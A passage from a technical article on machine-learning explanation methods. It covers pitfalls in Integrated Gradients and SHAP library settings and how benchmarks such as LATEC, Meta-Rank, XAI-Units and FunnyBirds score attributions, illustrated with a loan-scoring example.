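at the input (1, 50), with a baseline of zero. The slopes are the same everywhere, so the average gradients are (2, 0.1) and $x_1$ looks 20 times as important. Multiplying each by the feature's change from the baseline gives (2, 5), and now $x_2$ comes first. Only the second pair adds up to the score of 7 and fits the definition of Integrated Gradients.

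Some libraries let users turn off the multiplication. The setting is `multiply_by_inputs` in Captum's *Integrated Gradients* and `multiply_activation` in TruLens' *Attribution Methods*. Both are on by default. The unmultiplied numbers have a use, but they depend on each feature's unit, as plain gradients do. If $x_2$ is measured in hundreds, they become (2, 10), while the multiplied numbers stay at (2, 5).

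This setting might also explain the heart-trace result. A heart trace's voltage is sometimes negative, and the multiplication flips the sign of the attribution at those points. If only one run applied the multiplication, the rankings could easily be unrelated even though the plain gradients matched. Peter and colleagues did not test this, so it is only a guess.

Default baselines need similar care. Captum's DeepLIFT uses a baseline of zeros if the user doesn't supply one, and so does the Integrated Gradients code in PnPXAI, another library for PyTorch models. If a lender uses raw data, that baseline represents someone who asked for no loan. If the lender first rescales every feature to average zero, as is common, it represents an average applicant. In the formula above, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 40) changes the attributions from (2, 5) to (2, 1), so $x_1$ again has the largest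 attribution.

The user also has to choose which output to explain. With two classes, switching from the probability of refusal to the probability of approval reverses the sign of every attribution. Choosing between logits and probabilities is harder because the advice depends on the method. DeepLIFT's inventors suggest logits, but Lightrun's *Comment on IG tutorial on text* quotes a recommendation from the inventors of Integrated Gradients to use the softmax output, so comparing the two methods on the same output goes against one of the two recommendations.

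Some models have far more than two outputs. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* describes a genomics model that produces 1,000 logits, one for each position in a stretch of DNA. To get a single number to explain, tangermeme multiplies each logit by its softmax probability and adds up the results. Another library could reasonably combine the logits differently, and would then explain a different quantity.

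The sampling budget is how much computation a library spends on an approximation. PnPXAI's *IntegratedGradients* lists a default of 20 steps, while Peter and colleagues used 50. A budget that is too small matters more for Shapley values. In the loan example, software that samples only one ordering of the two features returns either (3, 2) or (5, 0) instead of the correct (4, 1). Larger samples reduce this error, though some variation between runs remains.

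Libraries and plotting tools can also treat negative attributions differently, by keeping the sign, taking the absolute value or showing only the positive ones. Suppose a lender is writing a refusal letter to an applicant whose long employment history lowered their risk score by 3 and whose missed payment raised it by 1. Ranking by absolute value puts the employment history first, and a lender who ignored the sign would wrongly list it as the main reason for refusal.

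### Checks a user can run

The easiest check uses a linear model, because anyone can work out the right attributions by hand. The model should have a negative weight, features on different scales and a nonzero baseline, so that different mistakes give different answers. For example, for $f = 2x_1 + 0.1x_2 - x_3$ with input (1, 50, 2) and baseline (0, 10, 0), Integrated Gradients should return (2, 4, −2).

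| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| (2, 4, −2) | Correct |
| (2, 0.1, −1) | No multiplication by the change from the baseline |
| (2, 5, −2) | Baseline of zero instead of the one supplied |
| (2, 4, 2) | Absolute values |
| (−2, −4, 2) | Opposite output, such as approval instead of refusal |

The test should run through all the software the lender will use, including any wrapper and plotting code. Passing is necessary but not sufficient. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, Captum's DeepLIFT scored perfectly on a linear model despite the softmax fault.

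Testing on a nonlinear function reveals some errors that a linear one misses. A course notebook by Potts uses $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, a function from Sundararajan and colleagues that rises to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients should return 1, while the gradient multiplied by the input returns 0. If a library's Integrated Gradients returns 0, it is probably using only the gradient at the input.

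Nobody knows the right attributions for the real model, but users can still check that Integrated Gradients attributions add up to the right total (the completeness property). In the loan example, 20 end-of-step slopes give a total of 5.1 instead of 5, and 40 give 5.05. A gap that shrinks like this as the steps increase comes from the approximation, while one that doesn't shrink suggests a wrong baseline, a wrong output or a fault. Captum can report the gap, which it calls the "convergence delta", for DeepLIFT too. For SHAP, which the lender with decision trees would use, the total should equal the applicant's score minus the average score over the background data.

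The sum check doesn't test whether the attributions went to the right features. In the softmax example, the two attributions of 0.116 add up correctly even though one of them should be zero.

A second library can help if it has its own code. Quantus takes all 26 of its methods from Captum, Zennit and tf-explain. tsCaptum is a wrapper around Captum, so comparing the two would mostly compare Captum's code with itself. The user should match the baseline, output, number of steps and multiplication setting by hand, and record the library versions because the code can change between them. A user's report on GitHub describes a change to Captum's DeepLIFT between versions 0.5.0 and 0.6.0 that seems to have missed the code for max pooling.

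If the two libraries give different results, the user can first compare their plain gradients, then run Integrated Gradients with a single step. If the gradient is taken at the end of that step, the attribution should exactly equal the gradient at the input times the change from the baseline to the input. If both libraries pass these checks, the difference probably comes from the intermediate points or from how the libraries average the gradients.

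## Benchmarks that score explanations without a known right answer

A library may compute Integrated Gradients correctly even when Integrated Gradients is a poor choice of method. No one knows the correct explanation for a real model, so researchers measure properties that a good explanation should have and rank many methods on the same measures.

Most measures test an explanation's faithfulness to the model, its robustness to small changes in the input, or its complexity, meaning how many features it spreads its weight over.

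### Taking features away

Deletion, the best-known faithfulness test, uses only the order in which an explanation ranks the features. The tester replaces the top-ranked feature with a baseline value, records the model's output, replaces the next feature as well, and continues until none is left. If $x^{(k)}$ is the input with the top $k$ of its $n$ features replaced, the area under the resulting curve is

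$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f(x^{(k-1)}) + f(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

For deletion, a low area under the curve is good, because the output should drop sharply early on if the explanation ranked the right features first. Insertion starts from an input with everything replaced and restores the top-ranked features first, so a high area is good. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) reports that image benchmarks usually set deleted pixels to zero and start insertion from a blurred copy of the image.

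The loan model, $f = 3x_1 + x_1x_2$ at (1, 2), has only two possible orders.

| Order of deletion | Removed features become 0 | Removed features take values from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Loan size first | 5, 0, 0: area 1.25 | 5, 5, 3: area 4.5 |
| Missed payments first | 5, 3, 0: area 2.75 | 5, 3, 3: area 3.5 |

When the baseline is all zeros, an explanation scores better if it ranks loan size first. When the baseline is (1, 0), the same loan with no missed payments, it scores better if it ranks missed payments first. Shapley values give the same rankings, since they are (4, 1) with the first baseline and (0, 2) with the second. So a method can do well on this test just by using the same baseline as the benchmark.

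Real image classifiers show the same effect. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on ResNet50, a standard image network, using more than 15 explanation methods, over 2,000 images and 11 ways of filling in removed pixels. The methods' ranking depended heavily on which filling was used. They also proved that, even for a linear model, the best method depends on how features are removed. If removed features are set to zero, the output loses each feature's weight times its value, and the best methods include Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the gradient multiplied by the input. If uniform noise is added instead, the feature's value no longer matters and the plain gradient scores best.

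### Using the sizes of the attributions

Deletion can't distinguish (4, 1) from (400, 1), because both put loan size first. Faithfulness correlation does use the sizes. It replaces random sets $S$ of a fixed number of features, and correlates the drop in output with the total attribution of the replaced features:

$$\mathrm{FC} = \mathrm{corr}_{S}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\Bigr)$$

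Here $x_{\setminus S}$ is the input with the features in $S$ replaced. The best possible value is 1.

Two features are too few to show how this behaves. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) has a credit example with four. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score when both are present, but nothing when only one is. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are therefore 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, in that order.

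Replacing one factor at a time lowers the score by 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, because replacing either factor in the pair removes their whole joint effect. The correlation between these drops and the Shapley values is −0.75. It rises to 0.45 when the tester replaces two factors at a time and 0.95 with three. A tester who reports only one of these figures could make the same explanation look nearly perfect or worse than useless.

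The example also shows that removing the named features and keeping only those features are different tests. A refusal letter with room for two reasons could name late payments and inquiries, which together account for 5.5 points on either test. A second letter could name credit history and late payments, which account for 7 points when removed but only 3 when kept alone. The second letter therefore scores higher on the removal test but lower on the keeping test. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the same reversal can occur between any two of three published measures: the removal test, the keeping test, and infidelity, the squared-error measure that Le and colleagues found to vary so much between libraries.

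### Measuring robustness and complexity

Maximum sensitivity is a typical robustness measure. The tester draws many inputs within a small distance $r$ of the original, explains each one, and records the largest change in the explanation:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\bigl\|\Phi(f, x+\delta) - \Phi(f, x)\bigr\|$$

Lower sensitivity is better. If each feature of the loan application can move by up to 0.1, the gradient moves from (5, 1) to at most (5.1, 1.1), a change of 0.14. The Shapley values move from (4, 1) to as much as (4.455, 1.155), a change of 0.48, which makes them look over three times as sensitive. But the risk score rises from 5 to 5.61 over the same step, and Shapley values have to add up to the score, so most of their change correctly reflects the change in the model's output. A program that printed (4, 1) for every applicant would get a perfect sensitivity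 of zero. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) also discusses the concern that existing measures may unfairly penalise changes in the attributions.

Complexity measures don't run the model at all. One common choice is the entropy of the attributions after rescaling their absolute values to sum to 1:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}$$

The loan attributions (4, 1) have an entropy of 0.50, (5, 2) have 0.60, and (0, 2) have 0, the best possible score. Sparseness, another measure in this family, is the Gini index of the absolute attributions, and higher is better. Economists use the same index to measure income inequality. An explanation that names only one feature scores well on both measures, whether or not the model uses that feature, so they make sense only alongside a measure of faithfulness.

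### Unrealistic inputs, ROAR and ROAD

In image tests, the output may also fall just because the altered picture is unlike the training data, as Sundararajan and colleagues warned. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data. Changing the filling affected insertion rankings less than deletion rankings, but they suspect this stability comes from a flaw in the test: insertion starts from a picture with no real content, so it gives the highest scores to methods that return the network to familiar inputs fastest.

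Better filling is hard to find. Picard and colleagues found that the network confidently predicted a class for most pictures that consisted entirely of filling. Software that paints in realistic content can leave the evidence in the picture. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the software will replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues propose a separate filling for each network, an image optimised to make the inputs to the network's final layer zero. This filling removed more information than the others while staying closer to the training data.

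As Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) describe ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, the tester removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new network was trained on altered images, their strangeness can't explain the fall. The paper stresses that ROAR takes a lot of computation, since every method and every level of removal needs its own training run.

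A more basic problem for a lender is that ROAR tests a retrained model instead of the deployed one. Suppose again that past applicants come in two types, (1, 2) and (0.5, 0). Removing either loan size or missed payments and retraining need not reduce accuracy, because each feature can be worked out from the other. By ROAR's measure, neither feature would matter, even though the deployed model uses both. That may be a fair statement about the data, but a refusal letter has to describe the deployed model.

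Retraining can also leak information. If an explanation method always picks out the outline of the dog, the removed pixels leave a dog-shaped hole that the new network can learn to recognise. ROAD (RemOve And Debias) avoids retraining and fills each removed pixel with a noisy blend of its neighbours, which makes the hole harder to see. The paper that introduced ROAD reports that this made the results of removing the most important pixels first agree with those of removing the least important first.

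Duan and colleagues tested ROAD with two networks, each on a different dataset, and with both orders of removal. None of the correlations between the resulting rankings was strong. They also object that ROAD replaces pixels with other substantial values and so doesn't really remove them.

### Quantus and OpenXAI

Most users would run these measures from a library. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) describes Quantus as one of the most comprehensive, with over 30 measures. These cover all three families and can be used to score explanations already generated with another library, such as Captum.

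*OpenXAI* describes a more complete package, with datasets, trained models, explanation methods, 22 measures of faithfulness, robustness and fairness, and public leaderboards. Its first release handled only tabular data, which suits a lender better than the image benchmarks do. Two of its faithfulness measures randomly disturb features instead of deleting them. PGI disturbs the top-ranked features, and a large change in the output gives a better score. PGU disturbs the remaining features, and a small change gives a better score.

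This avoids loans of size zero, but the tester must choose how large to make the disturbances. In the loan example, moving each feature by 0.1 changes the model's score by 0.5 for loan size and 0.1 for missed payments, so ranking loan size first gives the better PGI. If the tester moves each feature by its typical spread, which was 0.1 for loan size and 1 for missed payments, the score changes by 0.5 and 1, and ranking missed payments first gives the better PGI.

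Users should also read the formula behind a measure's name. *XAI_EVALS* (Seth, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) presents a library from the company Arya.ai. The library's "faithfulness" measure multiplies each attribution's absolute value by the change in output when that feature changes, then averages the products. Multiplying every attribution by ten therefore multiplies the score by ten. When features are replaced with zeros, the loan attributions (4, 1) score 11, and the plainly worse (4, 10) score 20.

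### LATEC

The largest comparison of methods and measures together is LATEC, from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* by Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024). They reviewed 18 earlier studies and found that most had tried a handful of methods with one or two measures per family. Some studies contradicted each other. For example, some rated Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from a late layer of an image network, as good, and others rated it as bad.

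LATEC covers 17 methods and 20 measures, of which 11 test faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity. Klein and colleagues applied them to photographs and other flat images, three-dimensional medical scans, and point clouds, which represent an object's surface as a set of points in space. They used three datasets and three network designs for each kind of data. Some methods don't work on some networks, which leaves 7,560 combinations of method, measure, network and dataset. Each combination was scored on 50 inputs, giving 378,000 scores in total.

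They first checked whether the measures agreed. For each combination of method, network and dataset, they collected the method's ranks under all the measures in a family. They then used Levene's test, which compares the spread of two sets of numbers, to see whether those ranks clustered more tightly than random ones. On images, the measures agreed in a large majority of cases about Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP. For occlusion, Score-CAM, DeepLIFT and the gradient multiplied by the input, the measures agreed more than chance would predict in only about 27% of cases. The significance level was 0.1, so random rankings should pass about 10% of the time.

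Agreement isn't praise, either. Most of the faithfulness measures agreed that Kernel SHAP was near the bottom on images.

Some disagreements between measures have an identifiable cause. Occlusion ranked third on images by region perturbation, which alters whole patches, but 16th by pixel flipping, which alters pixels in finer steps. Occlusion works by covering patches, so region perturbation nearly repeats the method. One method based on a network's attention weights ranked first by three faithfulness measures and 16th or 17th by three others. ROAD's rankings were negatively correlated with those of the pixel-by-pixel tests whose faults it was meant to correct. A researcher could often make a preferred method rank first by choosing which respectable measure to use.

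Klein and colleagues therefore designed a ranking scheme that shows how much the measures disagree. For each measure, they take a method's median score on every pairing of network and dataset, average those medians, and rank the methods by the result. Converting scores to ranks before combining the measures prevents a measure with very large scores from dominating the others. They report the mean, median and spread of each method's ranks, because a method with a mean rank of eighth could have placed eighth on every measure or split between first and fifteenth.

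#### The result for Expected Gradients

Expected Gradients, also called GradientShap, did best overall on faithfulness and robustness. It averages gradients over many baselines, so the user doesn't have to pick one. None of the 18 earlier studies had included it. Klein and colleagues recommend it as a first method to try, especially when there is no obvious baseline.

The detailed rankings are less favorable. On images, it ranked first by insertion, 11th by infidelity, and last of 17 by all three complexity measures. On point clouds, its average faithfulness rank was 8 out of 14, slightly below the middle.

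That last result may reflect the complexity measures more than the methods, because the measures treat every pixel separately and ignore where it is. Shuffling all the pixels of a heatmap would leave its entropy unchanged. Suppose one heatmap highlights a solid square of 56 by 56 pixels, and another highlights 500 pixels scattered over the picture. The square covers 3,136 pixels, so its entropy is ln 3,136, or 8.05. The scattered pixels have an entropy of only 6.21, so they count as simpler, though most people would surely find the square easier to read. Grad-CAM and its relatives produce broad patches, so they do badly on these measures, although Klein and colleagues thought their heatmaps looked more localised and less noisy than many that scored better. The three measures almost always agreed, but this is weak evidence because they share the same flaw.

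#### Settings in LATEC

Klein and colleagues advise against LIME and Kernel SHAP for high-dimensional data, partly because of their low robustness, but they gave each method only 10 samples per explanation. An image 224 pixels wide contains 196 of the patches they used as features, and 10 runs of the model are too few to determine 196 attributions. Much of the variation between explanations therefore probably came from the sampling. The advice may still be right, but this test can't show how the methods would perform with a normal number of samples. Klein and colleagues checked that reasonable changes in settings didn't disrupt their rankings, but only for the top five methods.

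### Meta-Rank and the choice of threshold

Duan and colleagues built a benchmark called Meta-Rank to check whether a ranking of methods from one experiment holds in another. They tested eight methods on six image networks and four datasets, removing either the most or the least important pixels first, for 26 test cases. They called two rankings strongly correlated if their Spearman rank correlation was above 0.8.

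| What changed | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Order of removal | 0 of 9 |

Rankings stayed consistent across different stages of training the same network. A lender that benchmarks methods on its own model may therefore not need to repeat the benchmark after a little more training, but it may need to after changing the model's design.

In LATEC, Klein and colleagues found that rankings mostly carried over between datasets and network designs. This seems to contradict Meta-Rank's result, but how the two compute rankings can explain the difference. LATEC averages over many measures, which smooths out a lot of variation, while Meta-Rank follows a single measure on eight methods, where a few swapped places can push a correlation below 0.8. A ranking based on one measure is probably fragile. Averaging many measures makes a ranking more stable but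 doesn't make it correct.

Meta-Rank's own answer to the instability is to combine the 26 rankings. It counts how often each method beats each other method, converts the proportions to log-odds, and finds one score per method whose differences match them:

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \ln\frac{P(p \text{ beats } q)}{1 - P(p \text{ beats } q)}$$

The gradient multiplied by the input came first with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. Deconvolution came last with −3.97. Under the formula, the 0.25 gap between first and second corresponds to winning about 56% of the time, so the top two are almost evenly matched. The gap between first and last corresponds to more than 99%. Meta-Rank didn't include Expected Gradients, which did best in LATEC, so it can't confirm or refute that result.

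Some benchmarks turn a heatmap into a yes-or-no mask before scoring it, so the ranking of methods can depend on the threshold. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven methods on 500 skin images by how well their masks overlapped with outlines of the lesions. LIME came fourth with a threshold of 0.3, second with 0.5 and first with 0.7. Its score was 0.1565 at all three thresholds, and it rose in the ranking only because the other methods' scores fell as their masks shrank.

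To avoid relying on a single, arbitrarily chosen threshold, Aksoy computes the overlap at 19 thresholds and uses the area under the curve. XRAI, which scores regions instead of pixels, then ranks first with 0.184, compared with 0.141 for LIME. The method still involves a choice, because it gives every threshold equal weight.

The paper's headline claim, that the threshold can alter rankings by over 200 percentage points, is misleading. The figure is the change in one method's relative score, and that method, plain Integrated Gradients, came last at all three thresholds. The study also measures agreement with lesion outlines, which is different from faithfulness. The network detected only 60% of the melanomas in its test set, so it may well have been relying on the wrong parts of the images. In that case, a faithful heatmap would overlap poorly with the lesion.

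### Testing the measures themselves

Sarpong and Commey, summarising earlier tests, report that several popular faithfulness measures correlate only weakly with one another, and that the method one measure ranks highest is often ranked lowest by another. They also report that some measures depend strongly on settings whose effect the measures' inventors never documented.

But disagreement alone can't show which measure is wrong. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) used decision trees, whose readable rules gave them explanations that were perfectly faithful by construction. A working measure should give these explanations a perfect score. In experiments on datasets with 52,000 images, even the best measure was 30% off, and they concluded that current measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Measures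 based on how smoothly the output responds might do better on neural networks, since a tree's output is a set of flat steps, but that would be little help to a lender that uses trees.

A measure should also give bad explanations low scores. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a deliberately wrong attribution called Fake-CAM that can beat leading methods on existing faithfulness measures. This seems more damaging than the 30% error, because a measure that is too harsh on every method can still rank them correctly, but not if it puts a fake on top.

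Robustness measures have had less testing. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) applied two tests, first developed for average and maximum sensitivity, to a wider set of measures. Only the Local Lipschitz Estimate, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, passed both.

Møller and colleagues instead trained a network to produce explanations with the largest possible insertion area. Their method, Ra-NEM, scores higher on faithfulness than the methods they compared it with, and also does well on average sensitivity, which it wasn't trained for. The title of their paper states a condition, that the result matters to people who accept insertion and deletion as measures of faithfulness. Once developers train a method on a measure, a high score on that measure shows that the training worked, but other evidence is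 needed to show that the explanations are good.

Their mathematics also shows that the ranking with the largest insertion area contains the best set of features of every size only if each best set includes the next smaller one. In the four-factor credit example, the best two factors to keep are late payments and inquiries, worth 5.5 points. The best three are credit history, credit use and late payments, worth 7 points. Because the best three leave out inquiries, no single ranking can give the best set at both sizes.

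Shanklin and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from the disagreements. They argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because a list of features could mean that the decision depends on them, that they are enough to produce it, or that they contributed most to it. Each measure tests a different claim, so the tester needs to decide first what the reader should learn from the explanation. For refusal notices from American lenders, they conclude that the baseline should be an approved applicant, preferably one close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them.

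This narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. In the loan example, both (1, 1) and (0.8, 2) score 4, the highest score the lender accepts. With replacement values from (1, 1), deletion gives an area of 4.25 if missed payments are replaced first and 4.75 if loan size is replaced first. With values from (0.8, 2), the areas are 4.75 and 4.25. A lender could defend either baseline, but the letter it sends would depend on which one it picked.

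### What a leaderboard position supports

A leaderboard is most useful for making a shortlist. A method that ranks near the bottom on many different measures, with sensible settings and on data and models like the user's own, is probably a poor place to start. Deconvolution's last place in Meta-Rank is weaker evidence because, although it combines 26 test cases, it rests on a single measure. Small differences near the top mean little, and so does first place on a single measure until someone has reproduced it with another baseline.

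A method's rank also doesn't show how good it is in absolute terms. Klein and colleagues state that LATEC compares methods with each other and doesn't establish how faithful any of them is, so the top-ranked of the 17 methods could still produce bad explanations. The raw scores don't help much either. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) reviewed 41 measures and found that few come with a threshold for what counts as good.

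The lender with decision trees has reason to be cautious because LATEC and Meta-Rank tested neural networks on images and three-dimensional data. The method LATEC ranks highest also needs gradients, which are zero almost everywhere in a tree. LATEC discards negative attributions so that it can include methods that produce only positive ones, but the lender needs the sign to write a refusal letter.

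The lender would learn more from a small benchmark of its own, using its own model, past applications, and a baseline that matches the comparison in the letter. It should choose the measures and settings before looking at any results, because there are so many that some combination would rank almost any method first.

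## Tests in which the right answer is known

A test with a ground truth, meaning a correct explanation known in advance, can show how far off the best explanation method is, while a leaderboard only ranks methods against each other. Researchers mostly get a ground truth by building the model by hand, so they know its formula, or by generating data from a rule they chose and training a model on it. They can also plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a background that gives away the answer, and check whether the explanations point to it.

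In the loan model, knowing the formula doesn't settle whether (4, 1) or (5, 2) is the right attribution. Anyone building a benchmark has to pick one, and the choice affects which methods do well.

### The blame problem

Suppose a lender invents loan applications in which only loan size and missed payments affect default, trains a network on them, and gets an explanation that puts weight on the applicant's postcode. The explanation may be wrong, or the network may have learned to use the postcode from a chance pattern in the data. In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, Akhavan Rahnama (2023) points out that a poor score in such a test doesn't show whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

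Most tests of local explanations have this problem. In OpenXAI's synthetic data, for example, the explanation labeled correct for one cluster of points omits a feature that the trained network's nearest decision boundary depends on. Deletion tests have the same problem. If someone removes a bird's body from a photograph and the network still predicts a bird, an explanation that highlighted the body loses points, even if the mistake is in the network's prediction.

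Akhavan Rahnama prefers to test explanation methods on interpretable models, where the true attributions can be taken from the model itself. In logistic regression, the log-odds of a class are a sum of terms $w_m x_m$, so each term can serve as the true attribution for its feature. But a method that explains a simple model correctly may still fail on a complex one.

The score also depends on how the tester measures closeness to the truth. If the true importances of two features are (2.1, 2), an explanation that gives (2, 2.1) scores better on distance than one that gives (8, 1), but worse on ranking because it puts the wrong feature first. For tabular data, Akhavan Rahnama leans towards comparing rankings, because users usually see the features as a ranked list.

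### Networks built by hand

XAI-Units, the benchmark that exposed the DeepLIFT fault in Captum, imitates software unit tests, each of which checks one small behaviour. Lee and colleagues set the weights of small networks by hand so that each network computes a chosen formula exactly, which removes the blame problem. One network returns a weighted sum of its inputs. Another has switches that cancel features, much as a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative. A third, for interacting features, has switches that each change a feature's weight rather than cancel the feature. Others compute logical AND and OR.

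They ran seven methods from Captum on 1,000 test inputs per network, and repeated everything five times. These are the mean squared errors, so 0 is perfect:

| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling | Interacting | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient × input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.094 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
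| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| LIME (plain) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |
| LIME (lasso, which shrinks small weights to zero) | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.058 |

Every method passed the weighted-sum test. Shapley sampling looks much better than the gradient methods when features cancel each other out, but worse when features interact. Much of this difference probably comes from how Lee and colleagues defined the right answer.

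In the benchmark's cancelling pairs, a feature adds 1 to the output and a switch cancels it. The benchmark adds the feature first and the switch second, so the true attributions are (1, −1). The gradient methods return (0, 0) because the cancellation makes the gradients zero. Exact Shapley values are closer but still wrong, at (0.5, −0.5), because they also average in the opposite order, in which neither the switch nor the feature changes the output.

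For interacting pairs, the benchmark uses the opposite order, with the switch first. Under that rule, the right answer for the cancelling pair would be (0, 0), and the gradient methods would have been exactly right. Neither order seems more correct, so I wouldn't choose between Shapley values and Integrated Gradients based on these two columns.

The gap between Kernel SHAP and Shapley sampling is more informative. Both estimate the same Shapley values, so a difference as large as 0.355 versus 0.010 must come from the estimation. Kernel SHAP probably sampled too few subsets of features, since its linear regression recovers the Shapley values exactly when it uses every subset. Lee and colleagues instead attribute the gap to Kernel SHAP's use of a linear model to approximate a nonlinear one.

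Lee and colleagues tried to test whether methods credit a feature whose value of zero matters, such as a heart rate of zero, but their test doesn't seem to measure this. Their formula for the true attribution compares each feature with a baseline of zero, so a feature already at zero always has a true attribution of zero, and a method can get it right by ignoring it.

Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same formulas. On interacting features, the error of Integrated Gradients rose from 0 to 0.084. The trained network hadn't learned the formula exactly (its prediction error was 0.032), so it's impossible to tell how much of the 0.084 comes from the method. On cancelling features, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients vanish.

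### Data from a known rule

In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) generated tables with 20 features, only five or six of which affected the label. A formula gave each row a score for each of three classes, and the label was the class with the highest score after noise was added. The formulas were linear in one task, used a few curved terms in the "sparse" task, and relied on products of features in the third.

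The paper also introduces a method, AGOP-IxG, which adjusts the gradient before multiplying it by the input's distance from the average:

$$e_j = (x_j - \bar{x}_j)\,(gM)_j, \qquad M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^{\top}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient at the input being explained and $g_i$ is the gradient at training example $i$. Multiplying by $M$ strengthens the parts of the gradient that recur across the training data and weakens the rest. In practice the method keeps only the strongest directions in $M$.

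Each cell below gives the rank correlation with the truth (higher is better), then the share of attribution that went to irrelevant features (lower is better).

| Method | Linear | Sparse | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707; 0.066 | 0.516; 0.244 | 0.534; 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642; 0.160 | 0.511; 0.409 | 0.466; 0.496 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559; 0.245 | 0.403; 0.453 | 0.432; 0.526 |
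| Gradient × input | 0.521; 0.299 | 0.400; 0.461 | 0.431; 0.536 |
| LIME | 0.696; 0.172 | 0.358; 0.619 | 0.230; 0.629 |

LIME did nearly as well as AGOP-IxG on the linear task but badly on the products, where weighting every feature equally would have put 0.70 of the weight on irrelevant ones. Katakam's conclusion that no single method dominates fits the results on real data better than those on these three tasks, since AGOP-IxG led on both measures in all three. It lost only when methods were compared on how many of the truly important features they ranked at the top, where LIME beat it on the linear task and SHAP beat it by 0.001 on the sparse one. On two real datasets, scored with ROAR, all five methods finished within 0.010 of each other, and AGOP-IxG came last on one and third on the other.

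The win on synthetic data deserves some suspicion because the right answers come from the rule behind the data, while the methods explain a trained network. That network matched every training label, including those changed by noise, so it must have memorised some examples, quite possibly using irrelevant features. Katakam scored only test inputs that the network classified correctly, but a correct classification doesn't show that the network ignored the irrelevant features. A method that filters them out may match the rule better while describing the network less faithfully.

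The correct answer for the two nonlinear tasks is also defined as the gradient of the score times the input, which is close to what AGOP-IxG computes. For a score of $x_0x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 1, 0.8), this definition gives (1, 1, 0.8) and ranks $x_2$ last. Shapley values with a zero baseline are (0.5, 0.5, 0.8) and rank $x_2$ first, so SHAP would lose points here even if it calculated them exactly.

#### Patterns instead of exact numbers

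In *Compare-xAI*, Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by testing for a pattern. In their cough-and-fever test, a model made of decision trees learns to output 80 if a patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise. The two symptoms play identical roles, so an explanation should give them equal importance, whatever the exact value. A tree has to split on one symptom before the other, so a method that credits features by their position in the tree can fail. In a variant, a cough adds 10 to the output, so the explanation should give cough more importance than fever.

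Belaid and colleagues collected 22 such tests from published papers and ran more than 16 methods on them. They ran each test once, with default settings, because they believe many users do the same. No method passed every test. The median method failed 17.6% of the tests it could run and partly failed another 38.7%. These results date from 2022, and newer releases may do better. A lender that uses decision trees could repeat the cough-and-fever test on its own software in a few minutes.

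They also left out any test where two opposite explanations could both be correct. This makes a failure hard to dispute, but it excludes cases where people disagree about what an explanation should show.

### Invented birds

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-drawn images to avoid the unrealistic pictures that deletion tests create. Each of its 50 invented species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and the software can draw any bird with a part missing. The 50,000 training images include such incomplete birds, so a test image of a bird without a beak is still the kind of image the network was trained on.

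The design provides two kinds of known answer for checking explanations. If only one species combines a certain beak with a certain tail, those two parts are enough to identify it. A network that classifies nearly every image correctly must use at least one such set of parts, so a good explanation should include one. Hesse and colleagues also removed each part in turn, measured how much the network's output fell, and correlated these drops with the importance the explanation assigned to each part. For a heatmap, a part's importance is the total attribution inside its outline. They used these and other checks to compare 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods.

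Removing parts measures what this network does, which largely avoids the blame problem. But it treats each part as if it acted alone, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge. The same procedure would treat (5, 2) as the correct answer for the loan model, which would favour occlusion.

### Randomisation tests

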